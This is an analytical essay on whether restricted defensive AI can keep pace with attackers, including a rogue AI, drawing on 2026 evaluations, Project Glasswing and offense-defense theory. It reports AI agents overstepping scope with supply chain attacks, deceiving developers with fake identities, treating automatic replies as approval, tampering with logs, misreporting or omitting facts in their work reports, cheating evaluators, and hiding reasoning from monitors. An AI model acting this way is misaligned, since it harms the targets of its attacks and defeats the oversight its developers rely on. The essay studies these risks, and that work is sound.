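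GPT-6 Astra is highly skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI reports that the model built a full attack on a web browser, so that opening one file let it run commands on the computer outside the browser's protective barrier. OpenAI also reports that the model combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user complete control. These findings would be valuable to a company trying to secure its browser. OpenAI gives the model its highest cyber-risk rating because of the same ability, and warns that criminals could use the model or that it could act without authorisation.

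Developers can't easily avoid this by choosing a model that isn't a specialist in hacking. Both Astra models that took over AISI's simulated company are general-purpose language models. Help Net Security explains that the test favoured them, because AISI had switched off their safeguards and one important protection in Windows, no security staff were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup gave them a better starting position than intended. But AISI had planted no path for them to find, and they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, much as they might in ordinary research.

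A builder can separate repair from attack by restricting what the defensive AI can access. The AI could receive a program's source code and return a corrected version, with no connection to any other computer. This seems a good design for making the world's software safer before a crisis. But it would not help remove a rogue AI from machines already running it, because the defender would have to break into them.

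### Whether models stay in scope

Researchers can't yet test a superhuman defender, but they can check whether current AI agents do only what people have authorised. The results from 2026 are mixed.

The most worrying results come from AISI's pre-release study of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet. Some of the agents assigned to carry out a security test made supply chain attacks, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. Nobody had requested these attacks, and the targets were out of scope. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). During its attacks, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

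AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out the full attack. Unclear wording may therefore account for part of the 29.2%, but not all of it.

Designers of limited AI often rely on the system to check with people before doing anything drastic. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, but it received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. In those cases, asking provided no human oversight. Tired officials approving hundreds of requests during an attack might not do much better than the automatic reply.

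AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the figures don't show what a customer would see. The model may also have noticed that the internet was simulated and behaved differently. AISI considers it possible, but not established, that GPT-6 Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

In OpenAI's own tests, however, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also says that, overall, Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

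| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed a supply chain attack out of scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results could be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. That makes it harder to certify a defender. A builder who had run only OpenAI's test would have concluded that the problem was solved in the newer model, while AISI's test suggests that the newer model was nearly five times worse than the older one.

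The problem affects models from more than one company. The Decoder reports that in another set of AISI hacking tests with clear rules, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes used shortcuts or forbidden methods, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Breaking the rules of an exercise is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but a defender that broke the rules in one job out of ten would be hard to trust with anything important.

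OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back, and that in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The decision is partly encouraging, since the company found the fault in testing and acted on it.

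Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, linked the fault to the model's persistence. The model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got difficult, but a model that keeps trying may also push past a limit. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less unauthorised behaviour. That is a problem for a defender, which needs a great deal of persistence because its opponent will deliberately put obstacles in its way. It also has to recognise whether a barrier is an obstacle to overcome or a limit to respect.

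GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released instead, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, as OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that Mowshowitz quotes. He argues that a similar score means safety is getting worse, because the dangers grow as models become more capable.

### AI that improves other AI's behaviour

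Some of the best evidence that limits can be made to hold comes from work on repairing bad behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to do alignment research. Two of the three researchers work with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its Claude Opus 4.8 model.

Chen and colleagues chose ten faults, including deception, power-seeking and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). For each fault, five agents read the research literature, proposed ways to retrain a smaller model and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each attempt could use one chip for about 30 minutes. An agent's score was the geometric mean of its progress on three to five tests, so a method had to make progress on every test to score above zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged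 the model's general abilities.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. In each case, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts, of which Chen and colleagues counted the best.

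Another experiment comes closer to what builders of a strong defender would have to do. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations and tasks designed to provoke the ten faults. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This is a small, practical example of Carlsmith's safety loop, in which people use AI they already trust to help them trust a stronger one.

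Chen and colleagues found their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

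The largest limitation of Chen and colleagues' study is that people already knew how to measure the ten faults it covered. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are too vague for people to check reliably. AI researchers could then produce a convincing safety case containing a serious mistake that neither they nor the humans noticed, even if none of the AIs was trying to deceive anyone. People would switch on the next system believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research of this kind. Their study therefore raises the safety ceiling for familiar faults, but a new kind of defender may have a dangerous fault that is unfamiliar.

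### How far a test of today's models reaches

If current methods can't keep GPT-6 Astra within its assigned scope, nobody should assume they would control a much stronger system. Success would be harder to interpret, because the same methods might still fail on a more capable system.

Passing also takes many tests. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Suppose a defender has to carry out 10,000 tasks in an emergency, and its builders want at most a 1% chance that any of them goes out of scope. Each task can then fail at most one time in a million, so the builders need about three million runs without a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on AISI's simulated company cost $168, and at that price the tests would cost about $500 million.

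A government could afford that. Making the runs resemble the emergency is harder. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was in a test. It was also better, in some tests, at hiding things from monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves well because it detects the test, three million good results are no more reassuring than a few hundred.

Tests of the defender won't include the rogue AI either. *Embedded Agency* explains that an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating a measure that people rely on. A rogue AI might find an input that makes the defender misread its instructions and keep that input secret until it was needed. Some dangers inside the defender may also stay hidden until it becomes strong enough to exploit a mistake in its own goals.

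AISI based its test of GPT-6 Astra partly on earlier incidents, and it thinks this method could be greatly expanded. It also admits that nobody has a good way to find failures that haven't appeared in previous models.

The most reliable approach is probably to apply Carlsmith's repeated safety checks to the defender, increasing its capability in steps so small that each result has to generalize only slightly beyond what people have already observed. In the experiment where Claude Sonnet 5 improved another model, the two were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But if each step took 60 hours, as that experiment did, a rogue AI that doubled its capability every month would gain about 6% during one step, and one that doubled every day would become almost six times as capable.

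## Whether defence can keep pace with attack

The condition *kA* ≤ *C* assumes that *k*, the capability a defender needs for each unit of the attacker's, is fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance shifts as both sides invest more. In many kinds of conflict, extra investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

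### Why early investment can favour attack

If a country can afford to wall only half its border, an invader can go through the gap. Doubling the budget closes the gap, so the second half of the money buys far more safety than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is the Maginot Line, the forts that France built along part of its eastern border. France didn't extend them along the Belgian border, probably in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

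Software works in a similar way. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users don't. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest model, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *a* of them at random, the defender finds *d* of them at random, and the defender repairs everything it finds. On average the attacker is left with

*a* × (*N* − *d*)/*N*

zero-days. If the program has 100 flaws and both sides work equally hard, the numbers are:

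| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly all of its 10. If each finds 90, the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker finds. Starting from 10 each, AI that makes both sides five times as productive makes the program less safe, because the attacker finds more flaws that the defender has missed. AI that makes them ten times as productive makes the program completely safe, because the defender finds and repairs all 100.

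The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time, so the defender has to find flaws faster than they appear. The model also assumes that the two sides search independently. If their tools tended to find the same flaws, the defender would do better, and if both found the same 50, the attacker would have no zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human experts do, which is a reason to give defenders the same kind of AI that attackers are likely to use.

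Limits on a defender can also keep it from ever reaching the safe end of the table. Suppose a defensive AI always misses 10 of the 100 flaws, perhaps because finding them means rehearsing attacks that its builders have forbidden. An attacker that finds all 100 will have 10 left to exploit, however much the defender spends. A limit on the defender's budget only delays full coverage, while a limit on the kinds of flaw it can look for may prevent full coverage permanently.

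Defence can keep pace with attack only if organisations pay for it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that a company that spends nothing will lose to an attacker who spends something. A large software company may be much better defended than a small hospital, and a rogue AI looking for computers to run on could choose the hospital.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side is ahead overall, since people use "balance" to mean the cost of an attack, the damage it does or the temptation to attack first. The aim is to help defenders whichever side is ahead. This is sensible for governments, but anyone building a limited defensive AI needs a rough answer, because it determines how strong the system has to be.

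### AI that repairs software by itself

Purely defensive AI systems already exist. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a two-year competition in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. The seven finalists' systems ran without human help. Each team had $85,000 of computing power and $50,000 of language model credits, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition. These systems had a fixed budget and a bounded task, so they were close to what supporters of limited defenders want.

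DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the results of the competition's final, in which seven systems searched real programs for 63 flaws the organisers had planted. Together the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), compared with 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each completed task cost about $152. Because these counts combine all seven systems, a company using only one should expect to find and repair fewer flaws.

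The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. All 11 were in programs written in Java, according to the slides of DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Six of the 18 were in C, an older language used in much of the world's basic software, and the systems patched none of those. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, particularly since the systems did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws.

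The final left out two of the hardest parts of defence. The teams didn't have to persuade anyone to use their patches, and no attacker was trying to exploit the flaws in the meantime.

### Flaws found and repairs installed

Finding flaws has since become much easier than getting them repaired. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public (Anthropic, 2026). Its first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said the model showed that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company restricted access so that defenders could repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

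Companies that repaired their own products had impressive early results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Volunteers, who maintain much of the world's open-source software, had more trouble. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company had told them about 530 serious flaws and that they had patched 75. The programme was only weeks old, and Anthropic's count probably missed some unannounced repairs. But some volunteers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

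By November the gap was much larger. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software:

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
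| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, or about 12%. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly, without an outside check, so some may be mistaken. Even if all the patches came after the April launch, maintainers fixed only about three flaws a day. At that rate, the remaining reports would take four years to clear.

This changes the result of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which treats a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it. If each side finds 90 of 100 flaws and the defender repairs all of its 90, the attacker is left with 9 on average. If the defender has an equally good AI but repairs only 12% of its 90, the attacker is left with about 80.

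VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher about the programme. The security company found only 217 repairs when it counted the individual entries in Anthropic's public ledger, which covers 7,349 of the findings. Between 8 September and 2 November, possible flaws rose by almost 12,000, repairs in the ledger rose by 15, and duplicates rose from two to 1,670. VulnCheck thinks the duplicates rose because other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, attackers could be finding them too.

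There is also some doubt about how many of the findings matter. The outside firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, but the maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine. Both figures can be right because Anthropic's 94% includes real bugs that a maintainer may see no reason to fix.

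VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because maintainers repaired the worst flaws in time, or because criminals still have easier ways to break in.

*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, says Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic won't release the details. If he is right about Mythos's ability, restricting access to it gave defenders little or no lead.

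OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved users. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that normally screen requests about hacking. Daybreak Red provides models specially trained in cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which carried out 95% of a set of advanced hacking requests. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out only 2% of them, even with Blue access.

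OpenAI made the AI more useful by training it to refuse less, and restricted its users instead, requiring them to prove their identity and accept monitoring. This is nearly the opposite of limiting the defender. The checks on users help against criminals but do little to stop a model that oversteps its limits on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry a risk of misalignment as well as misuse. It recommends that customers isolate the model from the open internet and use an automatic reviewer that can block risky actions.

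OpenAI reported in August 2026 that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, each of which could give an intruder more control over the computer. OpenAI was still working with others to repair them. Google had already fixed a serious flaw that the model found in the Chrome browser.

OpenAI and Anthropic now both emphasise fixing flaws. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* quotes OpenAI as saying in June that "vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." OpenAI is also offering $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, which are among the organisations least able to pay for defence themselves. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual shift from finding flaws to getting patches written and installed. Anthropic also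 promises in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy to include a possible patch with a report when its tools can produce one.

A patch protects nobody until people install it. Health care organisations take an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to an official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Anthropic found that writing a patch for a serious flaw takes about two weeks. If AI cut that to 45 minutes, health care organisations would be protected at most about 3% sooner.

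Much of the delay in installing patches comes from testing them and arranging to switch off equipment that people need. Letting an AI install every patch immediately would save months, but it would also give one system the power to change the software on millions of computers. A mistake or a hidden goal in that system could do as much damage as the attacks the patches were meant to prevent.

### How fast attackers are improving

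AISI measures attack skills with "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI must complete a long series of steps to reach its target. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges AISI was then using. On AISI's newer, harder range, the typical cost of taking over a simulated company has since fallen by more than half in under three months, to $168.

That cost is close to the $152 that DARPA's finalists spent on each completed task, although taking over a company is a much bigger job than repairing a flaw. At these prices, neither side is likely to run out of money for AI. The defender's progress depends more on the people who check reports and install patches, and an attacker doesn't need such people.

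No security staff were trying to stop the AI, so the range results can't show how capable a defender has to be. Tests that put AI on both sides and varied the strength of each would be much more informative.

A rogue AI that could copy itself to other people's computers would also be much harder to switch off. AISI tests the separate skills this would take, such as obtaining computing power. In December 2025 it reported that success rates had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. AISI still thought the models were unlikely to copy themselves this way in the real world. Those models are well out of date, so that judgement offers little reassurance about current ones.

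### How long a restricted defender stays ahead

Programmes like Glasswing assume that the defenders' AI is better than the attackers'. Criminals can always use open-weight models. AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best models on cyber tasks. It had earlier estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubled every 4.7 months. Putting the two together gives

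2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8.

A defender with the best available model could therefore complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as an attacker with an open-weight model could. If nobody upgraded the defender, open-weight models would catch up in 4 to 7 months.

The defender may have to use an older model, because its builders need time to test whether its limits hold. Six months of testing could use up its whole lead over the best open-weight models, leaving it somewhere between two months behind them and one month ahead. The tasks it could complete would be between about 25% shorter and 16% longer than those the attacker could complete.

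The calculation is only illustrative, because an AI that can do tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily beat its opponent. The doubling time is also an earlier estimate. If it fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the lead in task length would be a factor of 2.5 to 5. If AI progress became ten times as fast and the lag shrank in proportion, defenders would have only 12 to 21 days.

More importantly, a rogue AI could be one of a leading company's best models rather than an open-weight model, and then it would have no lag. Keeping the best models from the public protects people against criminals for a few months, but it doesn't give a defender any lead over a rogue version of the same model.

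The lag does give a rough deadline for defending against criminals. Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026, so by AISI's estimate, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November. By the start of November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Most organisations that took 60 to 90 days to install a patch could have done so in time if the patch existed by early summer, but hospitals that took 491 days could not.

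### The attack on Hugging Face

The best real test of detection and response so far was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it to its own agents. It was in the best position to do so, since the agents were running in its own test and it could read their records, although the agents had tried to tamper with some of them. A rogue AI on rented servers, with no developer looking for it, would presumably be harder to trace.

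Taking nine days to work out what to switch off is tolerable if the attacker isn't becoming much more capable. An AI that doubled its capability every 30 days would be 23% more capable by the end of the nine days. One that doubled daily would be about 500 times as capable, and a defender that started with a tenfold lead would have lost it before then.

A very limited AI could help by comparing an intruder's behaviour with the records of a company's own agents. This takes a lot of reading, but it doesn't require the power to enter or change anyone's computers. When OpenAI's research model reached the internet in September, detection took only minutes, but stopping the training run took longer.

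*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attack as a race, in which an intruder tries to get past a series of defences before anyone detects it. The chance of a break-in depends heavily on which side is faster. In a simple example, if an intruder has to get past ten barriers and has an even chance of being caught at each one, it passes all ten about 0.1% of the time. If the intruder becomes twice as fast, its chance at each barrier rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and its chance of passing all ten rises to 1.7%, about 18 times as high. The defender would then need 17 barriers to bring the chance back down to about 0.1%.

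A defender can be slower than an attacker and still stop it, because the defender controls the systems under attack. It can require a person's approval for risky actions, limit how quickly anyone can copy large amounts of data, or lock an account after suspicious behaviour. These measures are inexpensive and need very little AI, though they annoy ordinary users and could also slow a defensive AI when it needs to respond. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

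A government would have to decide who was attacking before it chose a response. Smith and colleagues report that players in "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack, wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. For example, the United States might threaten retaliation if the attack came from China, but it might need China's help to shut down the servers being used if the attacker was a rogue AI.

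A clever rogue AI would have good reason to plant false evidence against a country. Even without such evidence, officials might spend the first days of an attack preparing to respond to the wrong enemy. An investigator at Hugging Face, for example, could reasonably have suspected criminals or a foreign government on 16 July.

Many of the players said existing capabilities weren't good enough to respond to such an attack. They thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attack came from a rogue AI that had already spread as widely as the one in the exercise. They wanted the government to prepare AI tools that could analyse an attack quickly, infrastructure that could survive one, and a detailed plan. The exercise shows how knowledgeable people might react to the scenario, but it didn't test any actual defences.

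### Biology, persuasion and physical force

Barten and Martin warned that success in cybersecurity would not be enough if a rogue AI could win in another domain. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory, software is relatively easy to defend because a fully prepared defender can stop an attack at any single point and, with enough investment, can prepare at every point.

Biology probably fails the second test, and may fail the first. Copying a software patch costs almost nothing, but every person needs their own dose of a vaccine. Discovering that a virus is dangerous also doesn't make anyone immune to it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that is very good at predicting how proteins behave but might still struggle to find a cure for a poison designed by a somewhat weaker AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)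 cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

Restricting a defensive AI's capabilities is also a problem in biology, because an AI that designs vaccines needs much of the knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out of their models. Developers could avoid this by relying on protections that work against many diseases at once, such as cleaner indoor air. These depend more on money and construction workers than on a powerful AI.

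*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* also considers what happens when a field approaches a limit on performance, so that better AI no longer gives better results. Weaker AI eventually catches up, and the defender's lead disappears. This is very bad if the field favours attack, but it helps limited defenders if the field favours defence, because a defender at the limit would never need to become more capable. Software with a mathematical proof of security might eventually be an example of the latter, at least for the kinds of attack the proof covers.

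Persuasion is harder to assess. People don't have a fixed list of flaws that a defender can find and repair, and an attacker may need to fool only one of them. If a company has 1,000 employees and each has a 0.5% chance of falling for a message from a rogue AI, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Training that halved each employee's risk would still leave that chance at about 92%. The company would do better to limit the harm one fooled employee can do, for instance by requiring two people to approve anything important.

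In physical conflict, the effect of extra investment depends on the weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that ground invasions follow the same pattern as software flaws. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate its forces at a weak point, but when both are large enough, the defender can cover the whole front.

Building more missiles seems to help the attacker even if the defender builds interceptors at the same rate. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target, an attack with 10 missiles scores one hit on average and an attack with 1,000 scores 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fire enough interceptors to stop everything, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They think swarms of drones might be easier to stop with other drones, which can hover and coordinate, but they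 consider this far from certain. If AI-run factories let both sides build far more weapons, whether defence keeps up could depend on which weapons they build.

Better defences can also backfire when countries use them against each other. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies have no fixed tendency to help attack or defence, and that missile shields can make war more likely. A country that expects to survive retaliation is less deterred from striking first, so its rivals may attack before the shield is ready. The post concludes that peace depends more on diplomacy than on inventions, though it describes some defensive technologies as promising, especially against biological threats. Countries building defences against a rogue AI would need diplomacy with each other, even if it may be no use against the AI itself.
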